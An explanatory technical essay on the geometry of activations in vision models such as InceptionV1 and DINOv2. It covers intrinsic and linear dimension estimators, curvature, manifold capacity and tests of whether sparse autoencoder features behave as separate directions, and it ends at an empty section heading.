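# The geometry of representations in large vision models

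## What does it mean for a vision model's representations to have a shape?

A vision model is a neural network that takes images as input. Each layer of the network computes long lists of numbers for the image or for parts of it. Each list is a vector, which represents a point in a space with one axis per number. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, call this vector an activation.

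A single activation is a point, and many activations together can form a shape. If we photograph a vase while a lamp circles it and run every photograph through the network, the resulting points may form a loop, a bent sheet, a straight streak or just a cloud. This shape is the geometry of the representation. It interests researchers because a point's position on the shape often follows something visible (here, the direction of the light), and because the most widely used tools for reading activations assume the shape is a straight line.

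### From an image to activations

InceptionV1 is a 22-layer convolutional network that Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced as GoogLeNet in *Going deeper with convolutions*. They trained it to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet challenge. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position, every filter computes a weighted sum of the numbers it covers, and the layer sets negative sums to zero. InceptionV1 applies filters of several sizes in parallel and concatenates their outputs.

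An image enters the network as 224 × 224 pixels with three colour channels. Partway through, the network represents it as a 28 × 28 grid with a vector of 480 numbers at each position, and near the end as a 7 × 7 grid with a vector of 1,024 numbers at each position. The last steps average that final grid into one vector and compute the class scores from it. In this section, an activation usually means the vector at one position on one grid. The network applies the same filters at every position, so an edge produces much the same vector wherever it appears.

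DINOv2 and DINOv3 are mostly vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) presented in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. A vision transformer cuts the image into squares of P × P pixels, so an image of height H and width W yields N = HW/P² patches. One learned matrix turns the pixels of each patch into a vector, called the patch token. In the original design, the network then adds a learned vector that marks the patch's position, because the token otherwise contains no information about where the patch came from. It also puts an extra token at the front, the class token, which doesn't correspond to any patch and whose final value represents the whole image.

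From there on, layers of two kinds alternate. One kind transforms each token separately. The other, attention, mixes them. For every token i, attention computes a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ, each a learned linear function of the token. The weight that token i gives to token j is

Aᵢⱼ = softmax over j of (qᵢ · kⱼ / √Dₕ),

where Dₕ is the length of the query and the softmax turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to one. The output for token i is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ vⱼ, a weighted average of the values. Several such operations, or heads, run in parallel in each layer, and a further matrix combines their outputs. A weighted average always lies between its ingredients, and one account of DINOv2's geometry starts from that fact.

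Many current vision transformers also have a third kind of token, called registers, which are a few extra learned tokens that users discard at the end. Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, noticed that about 2% of DINOv2's patch tokens were roughly ten times as long as the rest, mostly in plain areas of background. A linear classifier could recover a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token, but only 22.8% of the time from one of these outliers. The outliers were far better for identifying what the whole image showed (79.1% against 17.1% on a set of aircraft types). The network probably overwrites patches it doesn't need and uses them to store information about the whole image. When Darcet and colleagues added registers to hold this information instead, the outliers disappeared. It is less clear what registers contain. *Vision Transformers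 Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that a single constructed token reproduces most of the effect of four trained ones, and suggests that the main role of registers may be only to hold large activations.

This matters for geometry. If 2% of the points are ten times as long as the others, they account for about two thirds of the total squared length, so a measure of spread would mostly describe them.

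### What the models learn to do

Unlike InceptionV1, which learned from labels, DINOv2 learned from 142 million unlabelled images (Oquab, Darcet et al., 2023). Training uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student receives one crop of an image, with some patches hidden, and is trained to match the teacher's output for another crop and for the hidden patches. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's earlier weights. Another term in the objective spreads the features of different images apart.

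DINOv3 (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2026) scales up this recipe from 1.1 billion parameters to 6.7 billion and trains on about 1.7 billion images. Over long training runs, the patch tokens lost their local detail, so Siméoni and colleagues added a step they call Gram anchoring. It computes all the pairwise dot products between an image's patch tokens, scaled to equal length, and penalises the network when these drift from the values an earlier version of it produced. The tokens can still move, as long as their similarities to one another stay the same. A full set of dot products determines the arrangement of a set of points up to rotation and reflection, so part of DINOv3's geometry within an image is an explicit training target.

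Stable Diffusion XL produces images from text. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) trained it to remove noise. Given a text description and a compressed image with random noise added, it predicts the clean version. To generate a picture, it starts from pure noise and repeats this step many times.

In one common set-up, the base version of DINOv2 with registers turns an image into 256 patch tokens, one class token and four register tokens. Each of these 261 tokens is a list of 768 numbers, so every image contributes 261 points to a 768-dimensional space.

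### Curves, and two ways to count their dimensions

A manifold is a set of points that looks flat close up but may curve as a whole, like a circle or the surface of a sphere. When a disc that is half white and half black rotates 180 degrees, the dividing edge returns to where it began, but the black and white sides have swapped, so the picture repeats only after 360 degrees. If the model's activation changes smoothly with the picture, and no two angles give the same activation, the activations trace a closed loop as the disc makes a full turn.

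One number, the angle, suffices to say where on the loop a point lies. The loop's intrinsic dimension is therefore one. Its linear dimension, the number of straight axes needed to contain it, is larger. In the simplest case

a(θ) = r (cos θ · u + sin θ · v),

with u and v two perpendicular directions of unit length. This is a flat circle and it needs two axes. Now suppose the activation also contains a component that goes round twice per turn, cos 2θ · w + sin 2θ · x, along two more perpendicular directions. The loop now needs four axes, and its intrinsic dimension is still one. Units that each respond only to a narrow range of angles would add many more such components. There is no fixed exchange rate between the two counts, and quite a few disagreements about whether a representation is "low-dimensional" come from mixing them up.

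Curvature measures how much a curve changes direction per unit of length. It is zero for a straight line and 1/r for a circle of radius r. Straight-line distance understates how far apart two points are along a curved path. Two opposite edges on the flat circle are 2r apart through the middle but πr apart along the circle, and only the route along the circle passes through other edges.

*Neural population geometry* (Chung and Abbott, 2021) makes the same point about neurons. If a population responds to two properties of a stimulus, its responses lie on a two-dimensional surface, but that surface may be so convoluted that it spans considerably more linear dimensions. Principal component analysis, the standard method for finding the axes along which data vary most, recovers only the larger flat space, so finding the surface itself takes nonlinear methods. Estimating the surface's dimension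 is a separate problem.

They also warn that real data are hardly ever manifolds in the mathematical sense, because a researcher has only a finite number of noisy points and must infer the smooth curve from them. *The geometry of cognition* (2026), a review of the neuroscience, distinguishes between subspaces that an analyst defines by running a procedure and manifolds whose geometry or topology is reproducible. Reproducibility seems the right standard for vision models too, since principal component analysis returns axes for any data, even noise, while a loop that reappears with new images is some evidence of structure.

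### The straight-line picture

Most interpretability tools start from a simpler idea, the linear representation hypothesis. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), who take it as their baseline for DINOv2 in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, state it formally. An activation a with d numbers is a weighted sum of directions, a = zD, where the rows of D are c directions of unit length (together the dictionary, singly its atoms) and z holds the weights. Three conditions apply:

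- There are many more directions than dimensions: c ≫ d.
- The directions are nearly orthogonal: the dot product of any two has absolute value at most ε, a small number.
- The sum is sparse: at most k of the weights differ from zero, with k ≪ c.

The conditions depend on one another. A space of 768 dimensions can hold only 768 exactly perpendicular directions, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number of available directions grows exponentially with d. This is how a network could represent far more concepts than it has units. Such packing is called superposition, and Fel and colleagues credit the account of it to Elhage and colleagues (2022). The overlaps cause interference. If two atoms have a dot product of 0.1, a reading along one picks up a tenth of whatever the other contributes. This is tolerable with eight atoms active, but interference from thousands would overwhelm the readings,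 so the activations need to be sparse.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a trainable version of the hypothesis. Its encoder maps an activation to c non-negative weights, at most k of them nonzero, and its decoder adds up the corresponding atoms, each multiplied by its weight. Training adjusts both to minimise the squared error ‖A − ZD‖², where A stacks many activations, Z their weights, and D the atoms. For DINOv2, Fel and colleagues chose 32,000 atoms and k = 8. Their SAE, which also keeps the atoms close to real activations for stability, reproduced more than 88% of the variance.

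A figure like that provides less evidence about the hypothesis than it may seem to. The researcher sets c and k, so two of the three conditions hold by construction, whatever the network is like. This training objective leaves only near-orthogonality open, so that condition is more informative to check.

The rotating edge is also consistent with the formula. The flat circle lies in the plane spanned by u and v, so a(θ) is a weighted sum of those two directions. But the example doesn't fit the usual interpretation of the formula, in which each direction stands for one concept and its weight for how strongly that concept is present, because neither u nor v represents the angle by itself. Much of the disagreement over whether representations are linear comes from this difference, since some definitions of "linear" allow curves and the one-direction-per-concept interpretation does not.

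### Where both pictures come from

*Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) traces both ideas to the study of the visual cortex. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained a learning algorithm only on natural images and required it to describe each one with few active elements. The elements it found were small oriented edges, much like the patterns that neurons in the primary visual cortex respond to. Sparse dictionary learning grew out of that result, and SAEs are a modern form of it.

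The same cortex also supplied a counterexample to the idea that each feature is one direction. A simple cell responds to an edge at one orientation and one exact position, while a complex cell tolerates small shifts in position. The classical energy model of a complex cell takes two filters of the same orientation, a quarter of a cycle apart, and adds the squares of their outputs. The two outputs can be treated as coordinates in a plane, where distance from the origin measures how strongly the edge is present and the angle gives its exact position. In 2000 Hyvärinen and Hoyer showed that an algorithm could learn such small subspaces from natural images. Each feature in their model is a plane or a slightly larger flat space, and the position within it also carries information.

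Neuroscientists who recorded from many cells at once also began to study the geometry of their combined activity, partly because single neurons often respond to several variables together. Chung and Abbott review this work, which they call neural population geometry. For instance, population activity in the system that tracks which way a mammal's head points lies on a ring. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends the approach for AI, on the grounds that the arrangement of activity limits what later stages can read out of it.

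The use of "neural geometry" to name a research programme is newer. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, has published posts under the title *The Neural Geometry Series* since May 2026. The opening post, *The World Inside Neural Networks*, calls the evidence for curved structure "abundant and undeniable", but its examples come from a mix of language, image and genomic models, and a curve in one kind of model is weak evidence about another. The research groups also overlap. Thomas Fel, first author of both *Into the Rabbit Hull* and *Structuring Sparsity*, moved from Harvard University's Kempner Institute to Goodfire, according to Harvard's *‘A beautiful puzzle’*. Agreement between those two papers should therefore count for less than agreement between papers by unrelated researchers.

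### What a wrong assumption costs

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues use the word featurizer for any method that splits activations into parts meant to be interpretable, and they treat each featurizer as a hypothesis about how the activations arose. An SAE assumes that activations are made up of separate directions. It will return directions even if the activations form a loop, and someone who reads the list of directions may never learn about the loop.

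The error is easier to see when editing a model. On the flat circle, the point halfway along the straight line from 0 to 180 degrees is the centre, and no orientation of the edge produces it. Goodfire tried the equivalent on a small network that predicts the next frame of a simulated car in a valley. The activations for different car positions lay along a curve. When the researchers moved an activation along the curve, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly over the hill. When they moved it in a straight line between two positions, the image became garbled partway, and on some routes the line crossed another part of the curve and the car jumped to the position represented there. The two edits used the same network and differed only in the path. This is a toy network with a single variable of interest, so the result is little evidence of how often large models behave this way.

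## How is the shape measured, and how does it change from layer to layer?

The damage a straight-line edit does depends on how strongly the activations bend. Researchers can't see a shape in 768 dimensions, so they compute measures of it from a few hundred or a few thousand points. Most of these measures became established in work on convolutional classifiers, which also produced the best-known results about how the shape changes with depth. One of those results has since faced a mathematical objection.

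### Counting straight axes

Principal component analysis starts from the covariance matrix of the activations. The eigenvalues of this matrix, λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … ≥ λ_D, are the variances along the principal axes, from the widest to the narrowest. In real data, noise makes nearly all of them larger than zero, so a linear dimension needs a rule about how many to count. Three rules are common:

- the number of axes that together hold 90% of the variance, which Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, used;
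- the participation ratio, (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²;
- the stable rank, Σλᵢ / λ₁.

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio and the stable rank both equal k. With uneven eigenvalues, these measures give different results. For example, the loop that the rotating edge traces might have a component of size 1 that goes round once per turn and a component of size ½ that goes round twice. The loop then needs four axes, with variances ½, ½, ⅛ and ⅛, but the 90% rule gives three, the participation ratio is about 2.9 and the stable rank is 2.5.

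The 90% threshold is arbitrary. The stable rank depends heavily on the largest eigenvalue, so a single dominant direction can bring it close to one even when the data vary in many other directions. Rescaling some of the units changes all three measures, and N points span at most N − 1 dimensions around their mean, so a small sample limits how many dimensions we can measure. Principal components can also produce smooth-looking curves from data that have no such structure.

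### Counting coordinates with two neighbours

The usual estimator of intrinsic dimension in this field is TWO-NN (now usually written TwoNN), from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017). For each point, it uses only the ratio μ = r₂/r₁, where r₁ is the distance to the nearest neighbour and r₂ the distance to the second nearest.

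To see why this is enough, suppose that the points lie evenly on a d-dimensional manifold, at least in a small region. The volume of a ball of radius r grows as r^d. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second neighbour, so the chance that it lies within half that radius is (½)^d. On a curve that is 50%, on a surface 25%, and in 20 dimensions about one in a million. In general, the chance that the ratio is at most μ is

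F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d).

The density of the points has dropped out, because packing them more tightly shrinks both distances equally.

So ln μ averages 1/d, and the estimate is d = N / Σ ln μᵢ. Facco and colleagues fitted a straight line to the same relation, which gives the same estimate with enough data. Suppose five points have ratios of 1.05, 1.20, 1.41, 1.83 and 3.16. Their logarithms add up to 2.33, and 5/2.33 is about 2.1, so the points probably lie on a surface. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) gives a shortcut, d = ln 2 / ln μ, where μ is the median ratio. Here that is ln 2 / ln 1.41, or about 2.0.

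The estimate depends only on the closest neighbours, so curvature barely affects it. For 2,500 points on a sheet rolled up in three dimensions, Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01. The method was less accurate on heavy-tailed data, where they estimated 6.05 for a 20-dimensional example. Dropping the 10% of points with the largest ratios raised the estimate to 22.16, and they then did this as a rule.

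Noise is harder to deal with. Facco and colleagues took 50,000 points on a plane and added slight noise in 20 other directions. The estimate was close to 2 when they used about 1,000 of the points, but it rose as they used more, because the neighbours were then close enough for the noise to matter. They recommend repeating the estimate on random subsets of different sizes and looking for a range of sizes where it stays constant. *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (Denti, Doimo and colleagues, 2021) extends the method to ratios of distances to farther neighbours, which are less sensitive to noise.

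High dimensions are hard to estimate even without noise. The median ratio is 1.41 in 2 dimensions, 1.035 in 20 and 1.007 in 100, so when the dimension is high, a tiny departure from the method's assumptions changes the estimate a lot. Ansuini and colleagues consider the method accurate up to about 20 dimensions and treat larger values as lower bounds. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that the underestimate grows steeply with the true dimension, which is worrying for a model like DINOv3, whose vectors contain up to 4,096 numbers.

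One way to check an estimate of intrinsic dimension is to compress the activations to that many numbers and measure how much accuracy is lost. Gong, Boddeti and Jain (2018), in *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations*, estimated that the 512-number vectors of a ResNet, a convolutional classifier, have an intrinsic dimension of 19. They then trained a nonlinear map to compress the vectors to 19 numbers. Accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes fell from 83.4% to 77.0%, so the 19 numbers keep most, but not all, of the information needed for classification. The loss was larger for a face-recognition network with an estimated dimension of 16, where the share of true matches accepted at a fixed rate of false matches fell from 71% to 60%.

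### What a gap between the two counts implies

In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, another convolutional classifier, Ansuini and colleagues found an intrinsic dimension of about 18, meaning that about 18 coordinates are enough to locate every point. But it took about 200 principal axes to capture 90% of the variance. If the points lay on a single flat 18-dimensional surface, 18 axes would capture all of it, which suggests that the manifold is curved.

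Ansuini and colleagues also checked whether the low figure was an error of the estimator. They generated random Gaussian points with the same covariance as the activations, and so the same linear dimension, but no further structure. The estimate for these points was far higher and kept rising as they added more points, while the estimate for the real activations was low and stable.

This rules out a single flat piece, but not many flat pieces that point in different directions. Together, three straight rods along different axes have an intrinsic dimension of one and a linear dimension of three. The linear representation hypothesis predicts this kind of arrangement. If each activation uses at most 8 of 32,000 directions, the activations that share the same 8 lie on a flat piece with at most 8 dimensions, and the pieces for different combinations can together span 768 dimensions. The curved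 and straight-line pictures therefore both predict a low intrinsic dimension with a high linear one, and comparison with the Gaussian control can't distinguish them because a Gaussian cloud has neither structure. Separate pieces are also plausible for images. Schulte and Rügamer cite evidence from Brown and colleagues that images of different classes lie on disconnected manifolds. Showing that activations curve therefore requires measuring the bending directly.

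### Curvature and shortest paths

Kaufman and Azencot (2023), in *Data Representations' Study of Latent Image Manifolds*, did this with local quadratic fits. Near any point, a smooth curve or surface is its tangent plane plus a small correction. For a circle of radius r, the distance from the tangent line at position x along it is about x²/2r, so fitting a parabola recovers the curvature 1/r. On a d-dimensional manifold in a D-dimensional space, there are D − d directions perpendicular to the tangent plane, and the offset along each of them is about

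½ xᵀHx,

where x is the position in the plane and H is a d × d matrix, different for each perpendicular direction. The eigenvalues of these matrices are the principal curvatures.

The procedure takes d from TwoNN, finds the plane that best fits a point's neighbours, solves for every H by linear regression, and averages the absolute values of all their eigenvalues. It recovered the known curvature in tests on spheres and ellipsoids.

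Estimating curvature requires very close neighbours, but in a collection of photographs even the nearest neighbour is usually quite a different picture. Kaufman and Azencot therefore made near-copies of each image. They decomposed it into components ranked by strength and removed every combination of the ten weakest, which gave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. Their results describe how activations bend when faint detail disappears, which could be quite different from how they bend as an object turns or the light moves. Curvature also has units of one over length, so a layer that shrinks all its activations tenfold raises their curvature tenfold without changing the shape.

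A cruder method divides the length of the shortest path between two activations by the straight-line distance between them. The path must run along a graph that links each activation to its k nearest neighbours. For densely sampled flat data the ratio is close to one, and for opposite points on a circle it is π/2, or about 1.57. If k is too large, links jump from one fold of the manifold to another, and if it is too small, the graph splits into disconnected pieces. High dimensions are again a problem, because random points there are all at nearly the same distance L from one another. Two points without a direct link are at least two steps apart, so the path between them is about 2L or longer, and the ratio is about two or more even though nothing is curved. Kaufman and Azencot raise a similar concern about a 2015 study by Brahma and colleagues, which used this kind of graph to conclude that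 manifolds flatten with depth.

### How many objects a layer can separate

Manifold capacity relates the shape of object manifolds to how easily a later layer could separate them. An object manifold is the set of activations that one object or category produces across all its poses, sizes and backgrounds. If we randomly assign P manifolds to two groups in a layer with N units, one flat boundary can almost always separate the groups when P is small and almost never when P is large. The capacity α is the value of P/N at which separation stops being possible, which Chung and Abbott describe as the critical number of separable manifolds per neuron.

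If each manifold is a single point, α is 2. Extended manifolds are harder to separate. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, derived how capacity depends on their radius R, relative to the distance of their centres from the origin, and their dimension D. Kuoch, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, use the approximation

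α ≈ (1 + R⁻²) / D.

With radius R = 1 and dimension D = 10, the capacity α is 0.2, so a layer of 768 units can separate about 150 objects. Halving the dimension raises this to about 300, and halving the radius instead raises it to about 380. The approximation fails for small manifolds. With R = 0.2 and D = 10, it gives α = 2.6, above the maximum of 2. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky found that capacity changes from high to low at a radius proportional to 1/√D.

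The theory computes R and D from anchor points, the points on each manifold that constrain the boundary, so they differ from the ordinary radius and dimension. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) defines the radius as the average size of the anchor points and the dimension as the effective number of directions they cover. A manifold could therefore be large in directions that don't matter for separation and still have a small R. For objects that consist of clouds of m images, *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (2021) predicts that D grows with the logarithm of m, so comparisons between layers or models should use the same number of images per object. Deriving capacity from R and D also assumes that the manifolds are randomly positioned and oriented. A high capacity does not indicate whether position within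 a manifold follows the object's pose.

### Distances that depend on the output

The measures so far use ordinary distances between activations, which treat a difference that changes the network's output in the same way as one that changes nothing. The pullback metric instead gives a step in activation space the length of the change it causes in the output. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation z, and let G_out measure distances between outputs. A small step v changes the output by Jv, so its squared length is vᵀ(Jᵀ G_out J)v, and the pullback metric at z is

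G(z) = Jᵀ G_out J.

The length of a curve is the sum of these lengths along it. If the rest of the network is one linear classifier W and we measure Euclidean distance between outputs, then G = WᵀW at every point. Any step that W maps to zero then has length zero under G, however large its Euclidean length.

Yu, Inal and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Neural Models Latent Geometries with Relative Geodesic Representations*, use the pullback metric to compare models. Two networks trained on the same images have different axes, so their activations aren't directly comparable. They choose a set of reference images and describe every other image by its distances to them under this metric. If both models represent the same manifold in different coordinates, the two lists of distances for an image should roughly agree.

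Finding true shortest paths takes a lot of computation, so researchers instead measure the length of the straight line between two activations, which is never shorter than the shortest path. For 100 images in small autoencoders (networks that compress images and reconstruct them), the two lengths ranked pairs of images almost identically, with a rank correlation of about 0.99. The straight-line lengths also matched images between independently trained autoencoders better than the angle between activations did, and the researchers report an advantage in large vision models too.

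Choosing an output is a problem for a model such as DINOv2, which doesn't reconstruct the image or name its class. Yu and colleagues train a classification head on top of such models, so the geometry they measure depends partly on that head. A straight line may also pass through regions that no real image maps to, as in the simulated car example.

### The hump in intrinsic dimension

Ansuini and colleagues applied TwoNN to 14 convolutional classifiers (AlexNet, eight VGG networks and five ResNets), using 500 images from each of the seven largest ImageNet categories. They represented each image as one point per layer, using all the layer's units, and estimated the dimension separately for each category. The dimension rose over the early layers and then fell towards the output. In the VGG networks and ResNets, it peaked at 100 to 120 at 20–40% of the depth and was often around ten by the output.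 The peak values are well above 20, so they are lower bounds at best.

On a mix of about 2,000 images from all the categories, the dimension of the last hidden layer ranged from about 12 in ResNet-152 to about 25 in AlexNet. Networks with a lower dimension in that layer made fewer errors on new images (r = 0.94). Training produced the pattern across layers. With random weights, the dimension was nearly the same in every layer of VGG-16, and in a small network trained on shuffled labels, it rose over the second half of the layers.

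The rising part of the hump can't mean that the layers add dimensions to the data manifold. Schulte and Rügamer point out that the layers of these networks are Lipschitz maps, which means that no distance grows by more than some constant factor L. One way to define the dimension d at a point is that the share of the data within distance r of the point shrinks as r^d when r gets smaller. After a Lipschitz map, everything in that ball lies within distance Lr of the point's image. The ball of radius Lr around the image therefore contains at least as large a share of the data, so the share can't shrink faster than r^d. The layer can fold or flatten the manifold, but the dimension can't be higher than before. Schulte and Rügamer also repeated the measurement on separate classes in a ResNet-34 and found the same rise, so a mixture of manifolds doesn't explain it.

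Ansuini and colleagues had already found a likely mechanism. A small network shows no initial rise on the MNIST images of handwritten digits. When they added a large random amount of brightness to each image, the estimate for the input fell from about 13 to about 3, and a network trained on the altered images showed the hump while still classifying about 98% of them correctly. A ribbon much longer than it is wide illustrates how this can happen. If the sampled points are further apart than the ribbon's width, their neighbours lie only along its length and the estimate is close to one. If a layer removes most of the length, as it might by discarding overall brightness, the points also have neighbours across the width and the estimate rises to two, although the ribbon was always two-dimensional. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) makes the same argument about a coordinate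 multiplied by a large factor.

Schulte and Rügamer propose that TwoNN-type estimates track how evenly variance is distributed over straight axes. They measured this evenness with the entropy −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each eigenvalue's share of the total, and found that it rises and falls with the estimates in language models, convolutional networks and vision transformers. This is in some tension with Ansuini and colleagues' finding that the 90% count had much the same profile in trained and untrained VGG-16, while the intrinsic dimension did not. The two groups summarised the eigenvalues differently, which might explain the discrepancy. A correlation across a few dozen layers is also fairly weak evidence about what causes either measure to change.

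How much the objection matters depends on what we use the estimate for. Facco and colleagues wanted to count the directions of variation large enough to matter, not to find the true dimension in the mathematical limit. Their example was a large molecule, whose N atoms can in principle move in 3N ways, though only a few of these motions are large. The hump is still valid as a count of the directions in which activations vary noticeably at the spacing of the sample, but not as evidence that early layers unfold the data into more dimensions. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) takes similar care to separate the estimator's behaviour from the representation's dimension.

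### Self-supervised transformers

Schulte and Rügamer used 5,000 ImageNet images to measure the class token in two sizes of DINOv3 and in a standard supervised vision transformer. They report that estimates rise in the early layers of all the architectures they discuss, so that part of the old pattern seems to hold for DINOv3.

Their impossibility argument is weaker for the class token, though, because it applies to the complete state of a layer, and the class token is only one vector in that state. It enters the network as the same learned vector for every image, so its dimension starts at zero. Attention then mixes in information from the patch tokens, and the class token's true dimension can rise from layer to layer without contradicting the theorem, as long as it never exceeds that of the images. An early rise in its measured dimension may therefore be partly real. The class token is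 also a poor guide to the patch tokens, whose geometry differs. In DINOv2, for example, Fel and colleagues found that the patch tokens' information about position collapses towards a plane.

### Curvature and capacity across layers

Kaufman and Azencot measured curvature in three VGG networks and three ResNets, each trained separately on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. In all 12 cases, the average curvature jumped after the input, stayed nearly constant through most of the network and jumped again at the output. In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, it rose from 0.00016 at the input to 3.0 at the output. The final jump was larger in more accurate networks.

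In ResNet-18, the final jump in curvature occurs across a linear layer, which can't bend anything flat but can sharpen an existing bend by squeezing it. The parabola y = x²/2 has a curvature of 1 at its lowest point, and if we shrink x tenfold and leave y alone, the curvature becomes 100. Averaging the curvature over all perpendicular directions may also contribute to the jump. A circle in a plane has one perpendicular direction. In a layer with 1,001 units it has 1,000, and it doesn't curve in 999 of them, so the average is a thousand times smaller for the same circle. On CIFAR-10 the output has only ten units, far fewer than the layers before it, which would by itself raise the average. On CIFAR-100 the output has a hundred units, and the jump was smaller. But the number of units can't be the whole explanation, because untrained networks of the same sizes had almost no curvature in their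 last layers.

These measurements can also be used to test whether the gap between linear and intrinsic dimension is a sign of curvature. In Kaufman and Azencot's ResNet-18, the gap didn't follow the measured curvature from layer to layer. It was large in the first two layers, although curvature was low in the first and much higher in the second. A large gap is a reason to look for curvature, but its size doesn't show how much there is.

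Results for capacity are more consistent. Cohen and colleagues applied the theory to deep networks in 2020, and Kuoch and colleagues later compared ten versions of ResNet-50, three trained with labels and seven without. The images showed 64 objects from 8 categories in varying sizes, positions and rotations, against different backgrounds. Capacity rose from layer to layer, while the radius and dimension of the object manifolds fell. Recordings from macaque monkeys showed the same trends from visual area V4 to the later area IT. The centres of the manifolds also became more correlated with one another in deeper layers, which fits poorly with the theory's assumption that they lie at random positions.

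In the later layers, the networks trained without labels had larger, higher-dimensional manifolds and lower capacity than the supervised networks, and their final values were closer to those in IT. Labels provide little training signal for preserving the differences between two pictures of the same bear. DINOv2 and DINOv3 were also trained without labels, so their object manifolds may keep more internal variation too, though their architecture is very different from that of a ResNet-50.

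Smaller manifolds aren't always better. *Geometric properties of object manifolds in neural network models of visual cortex* (Bonner, Elmoznino and Conwell, 2024) compared 492 networks by how well they predicted brain scans of people looking at natural scenes. The best predictors had object manifolds that were high-dimensional but well separated, so they could tell categories apart and still represent differences between images of the same category.

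## Do DINOv2's features behave like separate directions?

An SAE's settings don't determine whether its directions are nearly orthogonal. Fel and colleagues examined this question in DINOv2, in a study first released in October 2025 and published at ICLR in 2026. They looked for places where their dictionary didn't behave as the linear representation hypothesis predicts, and found enough to propose an alternative in which concepts are regions instead of directions.

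### The dictionary

The dictionary has 32,000 atoms for DINOv2's 768 dimensions, or about 42 per dimension, and eight may be active for each token. In an ordinary SAE, an atom can point in any direction. *Archetypal SAE* (2025), an earlier paper from much the same group, found that small changes in the training data then produce considerably different dictionaries. This is a serious problem for anyone using the dictionary to study the network. Older methods of dictionary learning were more stable but reproduced the activations less well. To address the instability, the paper keeps every atom inside the convex hull of the real activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages with non-negative weights.

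The hull of several hundred million activations is too complicated to compute with. Fel and colleagues therefore grouped activations from 1.4 million ImageNet images into 128,000 clusters and used only the cluster centres. The dictionary is then

D = SC,

where the rows of C are the centres and each row of S contains non-negative weights that sum to one. Training adjusts S and leaves C alone, so every atom is an average of typical activations.

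### How the activations use the atoms

Fel and colleagues measured how often each atom was active and its average weight when active. The more often an atom is active, the smaller its average weight tends to be. This is roughly what we would expect from a sparse code made of specific features, though the sparsity itself follows from the SAE's settings.

Three atoms don't fit this pattern. They are active throughout the dataset, with low weights, and indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. The hypothesis doesn't obviously account for features that are always active, but every patch has a position, so a network that represents position has to do so for every patch. There may be three of these atoms because position has two coordinates, and with non-negative weights it takes at least three directions to reach every point of a plane around the origin.

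The researchers also tested whether atoms coincide with single units of the network, using the Hoyer score. For an atom v in d dimensions, this is

(√d − ‖v‖₁ / ‖v‖₂) / (√d − 1),

where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of v and ‖v‖₂ is its length. The score is 1 if the atom involves a single unit and 0 if it involves all units equally. Random Gaussian vectors score about 0.2, and Fel and colleagues found that the atoms score only slightly higher. The linear representation hypothesis needs directions that are spread over many units, since otherwise there wouldn't be room for so many, so this result fits. But a circle or a curved sheet in an arbitrary orientation would also involve many units, so the score does little to separate the two pictures.

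### How the atoms are arranged

A dictionary of 32,000 atoms contains about 512 million pairs. Fel and colleagues compared the dot products of these pairs with those in two baselines, each made of 32,000 unit vectors in 768 dimensions.

One baseline consists of random directions. Their dot products are typically about 0.036 in size, and the largest is only about 0.2. The other is a Grassmannian frame, the arrangement in which the largest dot product is as small as possible. No formula is known for a frame of this size, so the researchers searched for one numerically for six hours on a GPU and brought the largest dot product down to 0.066. The frame removes the large dot products but leaves the typical size the same, because no set of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions can have a root-mean-square dot product below 0.036.

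DINOv2's dictionary lies further from the Grassmannian baseline than the random baseline does. If the model packed its features to minimise interference, we would expect the dictionary to lie between the two. Most pairs are still nearly orthogonal, but the distribution has a flatter centre and heavier tails. The positive tail comes from tight clusters of similar atoms. The negative tail comes from pairs that point in almost exactly opposite directions and often have opposite meanings. For example, Fel and colleagues show atoms for white and black shirts, for vertical and horizontal lines, and for a person on the left and on the right.

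A related test uses the dictionary's singular values, which measure how strongly the atoms together cover each axis of the space. For random directions, the values are nearly equal, between about 5.5 and 7.5. For the SAE, they fall off sharply, which means the atoms are concentrated along some axes and barely cover others.

Finally, Fel and colleagues tested whether atoms that are active together also point in similar directions. For each pair of atoms, they multiplied the two weights on every token, added up the products, and compared this measure of co-use with the pair's dot product. The correlation was 0.28, so co-use accounts for about 8% of the variation in similarity. The eigenvalues of the co-use matrix declined smoothly, so the atoms did not form separate groups, which would have produced a few dominant eigenvalues followed by a gap. The decline was less steep than in a random matrix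 with the same share of nonzero entries, but steeper than in a version with the real values shuffled among the pairs.

### DINOv2 or the autoencoder?

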